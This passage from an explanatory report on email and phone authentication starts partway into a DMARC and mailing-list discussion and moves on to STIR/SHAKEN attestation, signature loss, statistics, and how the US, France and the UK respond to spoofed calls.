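4. A subscriber's mail provider checks SPF. It passes for the list's domain, which does not align with the clinic's.
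5. The provider checks the clinic's DKIM signature. It fails, because the signature covers the original text and the list has changed it.
6. With no aligned pass, the message fails DMARC. The provider looks up the clinic's policy, finds p=reject and refuses the message.
7. The list software concludes that the subscriber's address no longer works and, after enough refusals, removes it from the list.

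The nurse's message is lost, and a subscriber with no connection to the clinic has been removed from the list because of the clinic's policy.

List operators get around this by changing the From line so that it aligns, which the IETF says all mailing list software can now do in some way. Some lists put their own address there. Others rewrite an address such as bob@example.com as bob=example.com@user.somelist.example, which lets the list send replies back to Bob. The IETF calls these workarounds "far from ideal" but firmly established.

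The change makes sender authentication less informative for anyone who relies on it. Once the list has rewritten the From line, a DMARC pass confirms only that the message came from the list. Any assurance that the nurse wrote it depends on what the list checked before sending it on, which subscribers cannot see.

Universities face both problems because their staff use mailing lists and their graduates often keep a forwarding address. DMARCguard found that 84% of 4,332 .edu domains had DMARC records, but only 761 of the 4,332 (about 18%) had reached p=reject. It attributes the gap to alumni forwarding.

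### Who should ask for rejection

RFC 9989 contains advice for both domain owners and receivers. In internet standards, capitalised words have fixed meanings. "MUST NOT" is an absolute prohibition, while "SHOULD NOT" allows exceptions when there is a good reason.

The IETF's main warning is that domains whose users might post to mailing lists "SHOULD NOT publish" a policy of p=reject. An owner who still wants to should first spend at least a month at p=none, then an equally long period at p=quarantine, and compare what happens to the mail. The owner should also keep users off internet mailing lists or warn them that their posts may not get through. Any domain that publishes p=reject "MUST NOT rely solely on SPF to secure a DMARC pass", because its mail would then fail DMARC when forwarded.

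*New RFC 9989 for DMARC and updated guidance for postmasters* states in a heading that p=reject is no longer the recommended end state, a change from the usual advice to start at "none" and finish at "reject".

That interpretation applies to domains that people use for everyday correspondence, but less to domains that send only appointment letters or bank alerts, because nobody posts to mailing lists from them.

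Google's *Recommended DMARC rollout* is much faster. It suggests a week at p=none, on the grounds that a week of reports usually covers all of an owner's mail, and then quarantine for a small percentage of messages. The second step relies on the "pct" tag, which the new standard has dropped. A week would also miss anything the owner sends monthly or yearly, so the IETF's timetable is safer for most organisations.

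The advice to receivers is stricter. They "MUST NOT reject incoming messages solely on the basis of a 'p=reject' policy". They also have to consider other knowledge, such as the message's content or the domain's usual pattern of authenticated mail. A receiver without such knowledge "MUST treat such failing mail as if the policy were 'p=quarantine'".

The IETF observes that few receivers make any allowance for indirect mail and that receivers often reject mailing-list messages with an unmodified From line. It adds that "it is unlikely that any advice in this document will change that". A domain owner should therefore assume that many receivers will apply a p=reject policy literally.

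A receiver can reject a message by refusing it with an error code while the sending server is still connected, or by accepting it and silently discarding it. Refusing it lets an honest sender find the fault, especially if the error mentions DMARC, but may also help an attacker work out what went wrong. Silently discarding it gives an attacker less information, but leaves an honest sender believing that the message arrived. Accepting the message and emailing a failure notice later is worse than refusing it during the connection, because the notice goes to the envelope address, which a spoofer may have forged.

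### The case for strict rejection

Companies that sell DMARC services want domain owners to do more than monitor. EasyDMARC calls p=none a temporary phase, and Valimail warns that criminals look for domains that use it. Both companies earn money from enforcement work, but there are good arguments for rejection that don't depend on their claims.

A quarantined message still reaches the recipient's account, so someone expecting an invoice may search the spam folder, find a fake one and pay it. Rejection prevents this. It can also help honest senders, who get an error message when a receiver openly refuses their mail but usually hear nothing when it goes to spam. Herr and Levine also accept that a receiver who overrides an owner's policy may let in more abusive mail.

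Most of the protection comes from the earlier move to quarantine, which already takes spoofed mail out of the inbox. Moving to reject stops only the fakes that people would have retrieved from quarantine and believed. There are probably few of these at a clinic, but they could matter a great deal to a bank. Rejection causes problems mainly for people who had no say in the policy, such as mailing list subscribers and the operators who have to rewrite their mail.

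An owner can avoid much of this conflict by using different domain names for different kinds of mail. The clinic could keep staff correspondence at harbourclinic.example under p=quarantine and send appointment letters from letters.harbourclinic.example, with DKIM signatures and its own DMARC record at p=reject. Forwarded letters would still pass, and staff could still post to mailing lists without a p=reject policy applying to their messages. A long history of correctly signed letters would also give receivers the "other knowledge" they need to justify rejecting a fake.

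The arrangement leaves the clinic's main domain with the weaker policy, and a scammer can choose to copy that one. For a bank whose customers trust its main domain, it makes more sense to put the stricter policy there and move staff to a separate domain, even though changing everyone's address is expensive.

### Attempts to repair indirect mail

Engineers have spent about a decade looking for a way to let mailing lists leave the From line unchanged. The best-known attempt is ARC (Authenticated Received Chain). When the nurse's message reaches the list, the list's server checks it, records that it passed DMARC, and signs that record along with the altered message. The subscriber's provider can no longer verify the clinic's signature, but it can check the list's signed record that the message passed on arrival.

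The provider still has to decide whether to trust the list, because a scammer's server could attach the same statement to a forged message and add a valid signature. ARC therefore helps only where receivers know which lists and forwarders to trust, and a small list may have no reputation for them to judge.

DKIM2, a proposed successor to DKIM, would reduce that dependence. Each server that handles a message would sign it for the next server and record any changes it made. The subscriber's provider could then undo the new subject line and footer and check the clinic's signature against the nurse's original words. The list and the provider would both need new software before the nurse benefited.

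In May 2026, the IETF reported that work was continuing but that no method of this kind, including ARC, was widely used. Domain owners planning a move to p=reject should test their indirect mail on the assumption that mailing lists will keep rewriting addresses.

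## Signing phone calls so that caller ID can be checked

The clinic in the email examples could publish its own keys and sign its own messages, but the user of a phone number usually has no such key. Under STIR/SHAKEN, the phone company signs the call instead. It vouches for the displayed number and for what it knows about its customer, but not for anything the customer says during the call.

The system grew out of an effort to stop robocalls, which are automated or prerecorded calls. Congress asked for its "speedy implementation" in a 2019 law, and by May 2026 phone companies had been deploying it for roughly five years, according to *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (Trusty, 2026). The FCC requires American phone companies to use it on the parts of their networks that use the Internet Protocol (IP), with a few exemptions.

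### Following a call from a clinic to a patient

Suppose the clinic rings a patient to confirm an appointment. Its phone company assigned it the number 202-555-0142, and the whole route runs over IP networks. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules that also describes the existing ones, gives the main steps:

1. The clinic's phone company recognises the customer and the number, and chooses an attestation level. Here it can choose A, the highest.
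2. It writes these details into a small token called a PASSporT and signs the token with its private key.
3. It attaches the token to the message that sets up the call, in a field called the Identity header. The header also gives the location of the public key for checking the signature.
4. Any companies that carry the call along the way pass the header on.
5. The patient's phone company fetches the key, checks the signature and compares the number in the token with the number on the call.

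In simplified form, the token contains something like this:

```
Attestation level:   A
Calling number:      +1 202 555 0142
Called number:       +1 202 555 0187
Time signed:         2 December 2026, 14:30:05 UTC
```

The token includes the called number and the time, which makes it hard to reuse on another call. If somebody changes the calling number on the way, it no longer matches the token. The patient's phone company also learns which company signed the token, because the public key comes in a certificate that names the signer.

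The patient may not notice any of this. Phone companies can tell the handset that a call has an A attestation, but they don't have to. In October 2025, the FCC proposed that a company showing such an indication should also show verified information about the caller's identity. The basic token contains a number but no name, though an extension called Rich Call Data can add identity information for the phone to display. Phone companies also use the result of the check in the analytics software that helps them decide which calls to block or label.

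Even an A, the highest rating, doesn't rule out impersonation. The phone company can correctly give an A to calls from a fraudster who opens an account under their own name and rents a number.

### What A, B and C mean

The attestation level depends on whether the signing company put the call onto the IP network, whether it can identify its customer, and whether it has verified the customer's connection to the number.

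| Level | What the signing company claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A, "full" | It meets all three conditions | The clinic calls through the company that assigned its number |
| B, "partial" | It put the call onto the network and can identify the customer, but has not verified the number | The clinic calls through a second company and shows the number it got from the first |
| C, "gateway" | It has no relationship with the caller, or cannot meet the conditions for A or B | An American company receives the call from a foreign carrier |

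A call with a B or C is not necessarily spoofed. The signing company just doesn't know enough to rule it out.

The clinic might get a B if it hires a separate service to ring patients with reminders, because that service's phone company has no record of assigning the clinic's number. The clinic's newsletter first failed DMARC for much the same reason, and the clinic solved that by publishing the mailing service's key. The closest equivalent for calls is a delegate certificate. The company that assigned the number issues it to show that the holder may use the number, and the holder presents it to the company placing the call. The FCC declined in 2024 to make phone companies accept these certificates, but in May 2026 it proposed to recognise them as valid evidence, at least between phone companies.

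Resellers create another gap. A business may buy its phone service from a company that has no network and buys capacity from a larger one. The larger company signs the calls, but its customer is the reseller, and there may be several more resellers between it and the caller. Its claim that it can identify its customer therefore doesn't mean it can identify the caller.

The standard also lets each phone company decide what counts as a legitimate right to use a number, but warns that the company's reputation may depend on how rigorously it does so. The FCC thinks some companies have interpreted this right too broadly, and has proposed that a customer's general promise to use only its own numbers not be enough for an A.

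### Who issues certificates and who can revoke them

An industry body called the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA) sets the rules for signing. It selects a Policy Administrator, currently the company iconectiv, which checks applicants and gives those it approves a credential called an SPC token. This is in effect a permit to sign, and is separate from the token attached to each call. The phone company presents its SPC token to a certification authority, which issues the certificate. The FCC counted 11 approved certification authorities in April 2026. Certificates expire, and a phone company needs a valid SPC token each time it gets a new one.

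To get a permit, a phone company needs a current revenue form on file with the FCC, an industry company code, and an entry in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database certifying that it has implemented STIR/SHAKEN or runs a programme against illegal calls. The FCC complains that none of this establishes whether the applicant is a legitimate business. The fee isn't much of an obstacle either, since for 2026 it is $450 for the smallest companies and $97,500 for the largest.

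More than 550 companies joined in 2025, taking the total above 1,900. Most signed up between June and September, following a change described in the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Announces Effective Date for STIR/SHAKEN Rules* (2025). A phone company may still hire another company to do the technical work of signing, but it must choose the attestation level itself and use its own certificate. Before the change, a call could carry the certificate of an outside signing service, so the signature didn't necessarily identify the phone company responsible.

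Companies mostly lose their permits for administrative reasons. In 2025, the Policy Administrator revoked 99 permits for unpaid fees, and 40 of those companies later paid and got them back. It revoked another 99 because companies had not supplied the revenue data used to set their fees, and had reinstated 20 of these by the end of the year. Seven companies faced revocation after losing their entries in the FCC's database. According to the FCC, STI-GA has never permanently revoked a permit for improper signing on its own initiative. It has acted after FCC enforcement, and it has raised complaints about attestations with some companies, which then corrected the problem and kept or regained their permits.

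STI-GA has reason to move slowly, because mistakenly revoking a company's permission to sign would remove the signatures from its honest customers' calls. In December 2024, the FCC ordered the removal of more than 2,000 entries from its database, and STI-GA found 52 possible matches with companies that had permission to sign. But a company might have a second valid entry under an affiliate's name, or might quickly file again. The risk of a mistaken revocation explains caution about uncertain matches better than it explains the lack of permanent revocations for bad signing, where the signature identifies the company.

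The certification authorities have faced even less discipline. To the FCC's knowledge, STI-GA has never suspended or removed one, although FCC staff have heard that a few issue a disproportionate share of the certificates used for improper attestations. The FCC calls these reports anecdotal and has asked for stronger evidence. However, STI-GA reports that several organizations applied to become certification authorities in 2025 and none passed its review.

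In May 2026, the FCC proposed making STI-GA vet phone companies more thoroughly, act on information without waiting for a formal complaint, and report on its enforcement every quarter. The FCC can also remove a company from its own database, which is more drastic than the loss of a permit because it stops the company's calls from getting through, not just from being signed. In September 2026, the FCC (2026) removed 14 companies and gave all other providers on American networks two days to start blocking those companies' calls.

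### How many calls arrive signed

The two main sources of statistics cover different calls. TransNexus, which sells software for signing calls and stopping robocalls, counts calls that its customers receive from other phone companies. TNS, which sells call analytics, reports separately on calls between seven large carriers (AT&T, Charter, Comcast, Lumen, T-Mobile, UScellular and Verizon) and on calls between smaller ones. Neither covers calls that stay within one company's network.

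In TransNexus' data, the share of calls that were signed fell from a peak of 49.3% in October 2024 to 40.4% in June 2025 (*STIR/SHAKEN statistics from June 2025*, 2025) and reached a low of 38.0% in September 2025 (*STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025*, 2025). In November, the shares of calls with A, B and C attestations all rose (*STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025*, 2025). In August 2026, the signed share was 54.8%, the highest TransNexus has seen (*STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026*, 2026).

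For 2025, TNS (2026) found signatures on 85% of calls between the large carriers and on only 17.5% of calls between smaller ones.

| Source | Traffic | Period | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransNexus | Calls its customers received from other phone companies | October 2024 | 49.3% |
| TransNexus | Same | September 2025 | 38.0% |
| TransNexus | Same | August 2026 | 54.8% |
| TNS | Calls between seven large carriers | 2025 | 85% |
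| TNS | Calls between smaller carriers | 2025 | 17.5% |

The recovery in the TransNexus series is large, but some of it may come from a change in the sample. The company drew its figures from "well over a hundred" phone companies in 2025 and from "hundreds" by August 2026. If the newer customers have better connections to other networks, the average would rise even if the older ones had not improved. TransNexus does not explain the rise.

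Only some signed calls have an A, which means that a company gives its full assurance about the number. In August 2026, 33.8% of all calls to TransNexus's customers arrived with an A, 5.7% with a B and 8.0% with a C. These add up to 47.5%, which is 7.3 points less than the 54.8% of calls that were signed, and TransNexus doesn't explain the difference. Between the large carriers, 93% of signed calls had an A in 2025, which works out to 79% of all calls between them.

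The large carriers have stopped improving. TNS (2024) had already reported 85% for 2023, and RCR Wireless blames the plateau on other companies' slow adoption of IP. It is harder to tell whether smaller carriers have improved, because TNS's figures cover three different routes and can't be read as a trend. TNS reported 17% for calls from large carriers to smaller ones in 2023, 21% for calls that started with smaller carriers in the first half of 2025 (TNS, 2025), and 17.5% for calls between smaller carriers in all of 2025.

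### How signatures get lost

A STIR/SHAKEN signature travels in the set-up message of an IP call. Non-IP networks use a different format, so if the clinic's call crosses one older, non-IP link between two IP networks, it loses the signature, although the number still reaches the patient's phone.

A company later in the call's path can sign the call again, and in some cases the FCC requires it to. But only the company that first put the call onto the IP network may grade it A or B, so the replacement signature should have a C. The clinic's call then arrives with the same grade as a call from an unknown caller abroad.

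TransNexus figures suggest that many signatures are lost in transit. Between October 2024 and September 2025, the share of calls arriving with signatures fell, while the number of companies authorised to sign rose to 1,840. More signers should have raised the share, unless signatures were being lost on the way or the mix of traffic had changed. TransNexus attributes the decline to non-IP links, and wonders whether some companies deliberately use those links to remove their names from calls they have signed. ACA International, a trade association for debt collectors, and others told the FCC that scammers' calls are deliberately routed this way to avoid blocking.

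Nobody has shown how much of the loss is deliberate. Phone companies commonly send calls by the cheapest available route, whatever technology it uses, and this would strip signatures unintentionally. Requiring companies to sign under their own names gave dishonest ones a new reason to lose the signature. But the share had already fallen by nearly nine points by June 2025, two months before the FCC announced when that requirement would take effect, so the requirement can't explain most of the decline.

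There is also a dispute over who should fix the problem. TNS says smaller carriers are replacing their old equipment far more slowly than large ones. INCOMPAS and CCA (2025), two trade associations whose members include smaller carriers, told the FCC that STIR/SHAKEN needs a framework for connecting networks over IP. A small company that has modernised still loses its signatures if the next company only accepts calls in the old format. In Canada too, some phone companies had only just begun signing because they were still converting from older networks, according to the regulator, the CRTC (2025).

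Since honest calls lose their signatures so often, a missing signature is weak evidence of fraud. Suspected illegal calls are also often signed. The Industry Traceback Group, a private body that traces such calls back through the companies that carried them, found that the originating company had signed the call in 65% of its 2025 tracebacks, according to TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025*. Still, the FCC suspects that some companies leave calls unsigned to hide who made them, so it has proposed blocking certain unsigned calls.

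### How bad calls get high attestations

In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received robocalls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The calls displayed a spoofed number, and the FCC found that a phone company, Lingo Telecom, had given 3,978 of them an A-level attestation. Lingo had relied on its customer's own claim to have a verified connection to the numbers the customer used. Any company that checked the signatures would have found them valid, even though Lingo's assurance was wrong.

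Several groups have tried to measure how common this is:

- **Spoofed businesses.** The American Bankers Association and others examined 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had an A or B.
- **Invalid numbers.** In TNS data for the first half of 2025, certain large carriers had given an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers. For other carriers, the figure was 57%.
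- **Tracebacks.** The Industry Traceback Group found about 75 cases in 2025 of a spoofed number with an A. In about 1,000 others, a company further along the route had supplied the A or B.

The invalid numbers are the clearest test, because no customer can have the right to use one. STI-GA's guidance lists an A on such a call as an example of improper attestation. The bankers' figure is the most relevant to impersonation, but it combines A and B attestations, and a B on a spoofed call may be correct because the company giving it makes no claim about the number.

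The traceback figures need the most care. The group investigates a sample of suspected illegal calls, so its 75 cases are weak evidence of how often spoofed calls get an A across the network. The 1,000 cases break the rule that only the originating company may give an A or B, and in some the signer wasn't on the call's route at all. About 45 tracebacks led to spoofed calls with an A that came from a hacked calling platform, so the signing company was a victim too.

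The receiving company can still learn something useful from an A. TransNexus found that in August 2026, 1.6% of calls with an A were robocalls, compared with 3.8% of those with a B and 7.8% of those with a C. These rates are a poor guide to fraud, however, because some robocalls are lawful, such as a clinic's automated reminders, and a scammer who speaks to victims live isn't making a robocall.

Because A is so common, it still appears on many robocalls. Out of 10,000 calls at the August rates, about 54 would be robocalls with an A, 22 with a B and 62 with a C. A would therefore appear on about 39% of the robocalls with a known grade, even though calls with an A are the least likely to be robocalls. Numeracle, which sells caller-identity services, told the FCC that 48% of illegal calls had an A. A phone company that accepted every call with an A would let in a large share of robocalls, while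 one that blocked every call with a C would also block about 92 ordinary calls for every 8 robocalls.

The signer's identity can separate these calls better than the grade can. Each month, TransNexus identifies the ten phone companies with the highest percentage of robocalls among the calls they sign. In August 2026, 71% of the calls these ten signed had an A, compared with between 62% and 71% of all signed calls, depending on which of the two totals is used. A high share of A grades therefore doesn't identify an honest signer. Another 27% of the ten companies' calls had a C, and 69% of those were robocalls. The ranking is by percentage, not volume, so some of the ten may be small.

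In September 2025, the top ten gave an A to 89.4% of their calls. The figure for August 2026 is lower, but the top ten may not be the same companies each month, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that bad signers are behaving better. Among all signed calls, the robocall rate for those with a B rose sharply in October and November 2025, then fell partway back over the next two months, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* and *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from January 2026* (2026). TransNexus advises receiving companies to track each signer's record and use it alongside the grade, which is close to what the standard's designers intended.

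Some fraudulent calls can get a high attestation even when the signer has done nothing wrong. TNS (2026) gives the example of SIM boxes, devices that send calls through large numbers of mobile SIM cards. The caller ID may show the actual number of one of those cards, in which case the check would find no spoofing.

Most illegal calls seem to come from a small group of phone companies. ZipDX, a conferencing company that also analyses robocalls, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it examined, and 45 for 90%. The FCC's database listed 10,872 providers in April 2026, so 25 is about one in 435. On these figures, removing a few dozen companies should greatly reduce the number of illegal calls.

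They might not stay away for long, though. The Industry Traceback Group identified an average of 30 or more new providers a month in its 2025 investigations. Some entries in the FCC's database used the stolen identities of real companies. Other phone companies also earn money from carrying the calls, which gives them a reason to continue. The National Consumer Law Center gave the example of SK Teleco. Other companies kept carrying its calls after being told through repeated tracebacks that it was a source of scam robocalls.

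About half of tracebacks led abroad in 2020, but fewer than 10% did in 2025. The callers may have moved their business to American phone companies, but the figures depend on what providers report about themselves, and a foreign company can claim to be in the United States.

### What the FCC's efficacy reports concluded

The 2019 law requires the FCC to assess the technology every three years. According to the FCC (2024), its first report, in 2022, found that STIR/SHAKEN was "effective as designed" but that the benefits depended on phone companies applying it properly. The FCC also accepted in that report that some companies might be applying the standards inconsistently or incorrectly, according to TransNexus' *FCC sends STIR/SHAKEN report to U.S. Congress*.

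INCOMPAS and CCA point out that the FCC based the favourable part of that verdict on how well STIR/SHAKEN authenticated caller ID, not on whether illegal calls declined. The system could pass this test while people received as many scam calls as before.

For the second report, the FCC (2025) invited comments on the framework "as a tool to combat illegal robocalls". According to Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2025), the agency asked whether to widen the test to cover the effect on illegally spoofed calls, or on all illegal robocalls. The replies concentrated on the two weaknesses already described. In *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*, TransNexus counted eight respondents who said that non-IP links undermine the system and five who objected to improper A attestations.

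STI-GA's *Federal Legislation* dates the second report to December 2025. Five months later, the FCC cited the report's findings on the uses and limits of signing when it proposed new rules. Signing gives phone companies information for deciding which calls to block or label. But the report acknowledged that companies were attaching improper attestations, and linked these to inaccurate blocking and labelling. It found that trust in the system can break down when some companies apply the standards incorrectly or inconsistently.

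These findings concern how well the system provides information, and they don't measure how much fraud it has prevented. INCOMPAS and CCA told the FCC in November 2025 that illegal robocalls remained "persistently high" even though the system was widely deployed. That doesn't prove signing has failed, since there might have been even more illegal calls without it.

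## Deciding whether to block unsigned calls

A call's signature affects the person answering only if a phone company acts on it, and regulators differ on what companies should do with calls without one. The FCC wants American phone companies to block certain unsigned calls. French law requires operators to cut off any call they cannot authenticate. The UK has declined to sign calls for now, and its phone companies instead block many calls from abroad that show a British number.

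### What the FCC proposed in May 2026

The FCC proposed three rules that depend on one another. If the clinic's call to its patient passes through several companies, the rules would work like this:

- No company may deliberately send the call over a non-IP network when it could use a route that carries signatures.
- A company that receives the call over IP without a signature must block it.
- An intermediate company that receives the call from a non-IP network must sign it before passing it on over IP.

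At present, only the first intermediate company on the route has to sign a call that reaches it unsigned. If an older link further along strips that signature, nobody has to replace it. The proposal would extend the duty to every intermediate company, though their signatures could only give a C-level attestation. The current rules also let a company remove a signature for technical or security reasons. Under the proposal, it would have to sign the call again before sending it on over IP.

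The FCC describes unsigned IP calls as "presumptively unlawful". Phone companies must already sign calls on their IP networks, and the extended duty would cover calls that come from older networks. Once both duties apply, an IP call between two American companies should lack a signature only if someone has broken a rule. In the tracebacks described earlier, the originating company had left about 35% of the suspected illegal calls unsigned, which the FCC cites as a sign that some companies may be breaking the rules.

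The presumption concerns the phone company's conduct, not the caller's honesty, so the clinic's calls will be blocked if its phone company neglects to sign them. The presumption's reliability also depends on the duty to sign calls. The FCC proposes the same start date for all the rules, but asks whether some should start at different times. It would be safer to start the signing duty first, count the IP calls that still arrive unsigned, and only then begin blocking. The FCC doesn't yet have that count, and asks phone companies how common unsigned calls are and how many legitimate ones the rule would block.

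The May document is a proposal, so it creates no duties. Final comments are due 60 days after the notice appears in the Federal Register, and the FCC suggests that the rules take effect at least 12 months after it publishes an order adopting them. On that timetable, mandatory blocking could not start before July 2027, and no American phone company was required to do it in December 2026.

### Which calls the blocking rule would spare

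| How the call arrives | What the company receiving it would do |
|---|---|
| Over IP with a signature | Handle it as now |
| Over IP from another American company, unsigned | Block it |
| From a non-IP network | Accept it, and sign it before passing it on over IP |
| From a foreign company, at a gateway | Accept it, and sign it if it shows an American number and continues over IP |
| A public-safety call, such as one to 911 or the 988 crisis line | Let it through |

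A gateway is the American company that first receives a call from abroad. The FCC exempts gateways because foreign companies may be unable to sign calls. Gateways must already sign calls that show American numbers, so these should have a C by the time the next company receives them. The blocking rule doesn't cover calls that show foreign numbers, and the FCC asks whether it has a legal basis for including them.

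For public-safety calls, blocking a real emergency call is a greater risk than letting a spoofed one through. The FCC's existing exceptions mention 911 but not 988, the suicide and crisis line. The FCC asks whether to add 988, and whether an explicit exception would expose the line to more spoofed calls and take up its staff's time.

The non-IP exemption leaves the largest gap. The FCC itself raises the possibility that a dishonest phone company could give up its IP connections and hand over every call in the older format. The ban on deliberate non-IP routing is supposed to prevent this, but it applies only to a company that has a suitable IP route and avoids it on purpose. Many companies choose the cheapest route, so intent will be hard to prove. The FCC asks whether it should hold companies responsible for non-IP routing regardless of intent.

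### The objections so far

The FCC has rejected two of these ideas before. In 2020, it declined to ban non-IP routing when an IP route was available, because signing was new and it didn't want to interfere with how companies routed calls. In 2023, it declined to make every intermediate company sign, partly because of the burden. It now argues that signing is widespread but signatures still get lost, and that many intermediate companies can probably sign already, since any of them might be first on a route. Data support the first argument, but the second is a guess, and the FCC asks for evidence on it.

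Other objections concern companies that might be unable to sign calls. INCOMPAS argued in July 2023 that many providers cannot get the company code they need for a signing permit. A month earlier, ZipDX had told the FCC that resellers could get permits if the FCC required it. FCC staff later reviewed 338 database entries from companies that said they could not get a permit. In 272 of these, the reason given was actually that the company did not control the necessary network equipment, and staff found another 57 explanations inadequate. The rest came from relay services for people with hearing or speech disabilities, which complain that some phone companies already treat their calls as unsigned or threaten to. The FCC has not decided how to handle them.

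The Satellite Industry Association had more success. A week before the vote, it asked the FCC to remove or revise a plan to end an exemption for small satellite companies. In the version it adopted, the FCC only asks whether to end the exemption, which nine companies claim.

T-Mobile reported that forwarded calls sometimes lack the proper headers, so analytics software blocks or labels them wrongly. Forwarded email can usually still be authenticated with DKIM, but an unsigned call has no second check, so blocking unsigned calls has to wait until companies fix the forwarding.

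ZipDX has suggested responses milder than blocking. A company that accepts an unsigned call could record which company handed it over and whether it came over IP, which would help investigators without stopping the call. Phone companies could also let customers send calls from suspect signers straight to voicemail. This is the closest phone equivalent of an email quarantine folder, and an honest caller could still leave a message. Somos, which manages America's toll-free numbers, argues instead that phone companies should increasingly treat a call showing an American number without verifiable credentials as unauthorised spoofing, and that the FCC should prohibit such calls.

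### Vetting customers and carriers

Blocking unsigned calls does not stop scam calls that have a valid signature. The FCC has therefore proposed stronger requirements to identify who is behind the calls.

Companies that originate calls already have to know their customers and take effective measures against illegal calls, but the rule lets them decide how. On 30 April 2026, the FCC proposed clearer requirements for screening new and renewing customers, according to an announcement carried by Telecompetitor (2026). It asked what information companies should verify and keep, and when they should check it again.

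The May proposal does the same for companies that hand calls to one another. According to the FCC's summary, a phone company would have to collect and verify information about each company that sends it calls, monitor the traffic, and refuse or end service when the evidence shows a bad actor. The proposed base penalty is $2,500 for each call that results from a failure to do so, compared with $1,000 for a call that breaks the rules on attestation or unsigned calls.

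Vetting these companies matters because foreign scammers can use them to reach American phones. The American Bankers Association and others told the FCC that most illegal calls start inside the United States, because illegal callers typically set up phone companies there. Once the victim answers, a second internet call connects the scammer, who may be on another continent. Gateways don't register this as a call from abroad, and the American company can sign it.

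In November 2026, the FCC also voted to bar three Chinese carriers from direct access to American phone numbers. Such measures limit who can get numbers, so they apply before there is any call to sign.

### Showing a verified name

In October 2025, the FCC proposed that when a handset shows that a call has an A-level attestation, it should also show verified caller information. The clinic's patient might then see the clinic's name as well as its number.

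However, a phone company that chooses not to pass on the A rating would not have to show a name either. The name is also only as reliable as the company that checked it. TNS warned the FCC that bad actors would look for the weakest protections, as they had with signing. Numeracle was more hopeful, provided that originating companies supply names under meaningful standards and enforcement. If a scammer's front company passes a careless check, the scammer gets a verified name, which is probably more persuasive than an unfamiliar number with no name. So it would make sense to settle the customer-screening rules before encouraging people to trust the names.

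Another proposal, from April 2025, would require phone companies to authenticate calls on non-IP networks. It was still pending in May 2026. If the FCC adopts it, fewer calls will need the non-IP exemption. The FCC also asks whether the requirement could replace the ban on deliberate non-IP routing. But companies might have to pay to add to equipment that the FCC is also encouraging them to retire.

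### How France cuts off calls and hides numbers

France has gone further than the American proposal, although it took more than four years to begin. A law of July 2020 requires operators to authenticate the caller's number and cut off any call they can't authenticate. The formal deadline passed in June 2023, but Ofcom's *Calling Line Identification (CLI) authentication assessment and future roadmap* (2024) cites press reports from the time which indicated that the authorities would not yet enforce the rules.

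The French telecoms regulator, Arcep, said in its statement *Combatting scam calls* that operators began to apply the system gradually in October 2024. The consumer group UFC-Que Choisir pointed out in *Deux mesures efficaces pour les consommateurs* (2025) that in January 2025 the cut-off applied only to calls to or from landlines, although most fraudulent calls went to mobiles. By December 2025, almost every operator was using the system, according to Arcep's *Keeping consumers informed and better protected, efficient number management* (2025).

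The main gap in blocking was French mobile numbers used abroad. When a French customer on holiday calls home, the call may enter France through a foreign network, in a way that means the French operator can't check the number. A scammer's call from a spoofed French mobile number can look the same. Operators let both through because blocking them would cut off travellers' real calls.

Since 1 January 2026, Arcep has required operators to deliver these calls but replace the number with "No caller ID". The rule affects fewer and fewer honest callers, because newer roaming technology lets operators authenticate the number. That technology already covered more than 80% of calls from French customers abroad at the end of 2025. The rule starts in 2028 in the territory of Saint Martin, where roaming arrangements are unusual.

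Arcep recommends the same treatment when old or limited equipment loses the authentication data while rerouting a call. The operator should keep the original signature, document the technical reason and tell Arcep what it is doing to fix the fault. Arcep has also tightened the first check, made by the operator where a call starts. That operator must list in the customer's contract the numbers the customer may show, and use technical means to stop the customer from showing any others.

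Hiding the number is another useful option, besides delivering, labelling, quarantining or blocking the call. It removes the false number a spoofer relies on but still lets an honest traveller get through. "No caller ID" also doesn't imply that the caller is dishonest, because people can choose to hide their own numbers. But the phone still rings, and the caller can still claim to be from the bank.

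The available figures on results are discouraging. Spoofing reports to Arcep rose from 531 in 2023 to more than 19,000 in 2025, which Arcep takes as proof that scammers have found ways round the system. Complaints about unsolicited or abusive calls and messages rose by 113% in 2025, according to The Connexion's *Reports of scam calls in France more than double in a year* (2026).

That is probably right, but the figures don't show that spoofing grew thirty-six-fold. Many reports come from people who got calls from angry strangers after scammers spoofed their numbers. If the cut-off made landline numbers harder to spoof, scammers had more reason to use real people's mobile numbers, and reports could rise even if the total number of spoofed calls fell. More people may also have learned where to complain. The figures leave out the calls operators cut off and the money victims lost, and they all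 come from before operators began hiding numbers.

In January 2026, Arcep opened an inquiry into every operator allowed to assign French numbers, to find out how spoofed calls get in and whether the operators are doing the checks. Signing should help with this because the authentication data identifies the operator where a call started.

### Why the UK chose to block by origin

In 2023, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, consulted on a system much like the French one. Phone companies would have vouched for almost all calls with British numbers, and by default the receiving company would not have connected a call without that assurance. In February 2024, Ofcom decided not to proceed "at this time", for three main reasons:

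- Foreign phone companies would not have to sign, so British gateways would end up signing for them. That identifies the company that let a call in but not whether the number is genuine. BT, the largest landline company, added that any enforcement would come after the scammer had already reached the victim.
- Signing could not separate British customers roaming abroad from scammers showing British mobile numbers.
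- The system would be complex, costly and slow to build, and many companies were still replacing their non-IP networks.

Consumer groups had generally favoured signing calls. The objections came mostly from phone companies, which would have had to pay for it, but France's experience supports the objection about roaming. Ireland's regulator had also rejected STIR/SHAKEN in 2023. Ofcom may still reconsider signing if its other measures don't reduce scam calls soon enough.

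Those measures rely on where a call enters the network. A gateway can block most calls from abroad that show a British landline number, without needing a signature, because few legitimate calls arrive that way. Every call carries a Network Number, which tells phone companies where the call came from, and a Presentation Number, which the recipient sees. Ofcom first told companies to block foreign calls with a British landline as the Network Number, but scammers could get round this by using the British number only as the Presentation Number. In July 2024, Ofcom's *Clamping down on scam calls from abroad* (2024) announced stronger guidance that also covers the Presentation Number, with a few exceptions for legitimate uses. The guidance took effect in January 2025.

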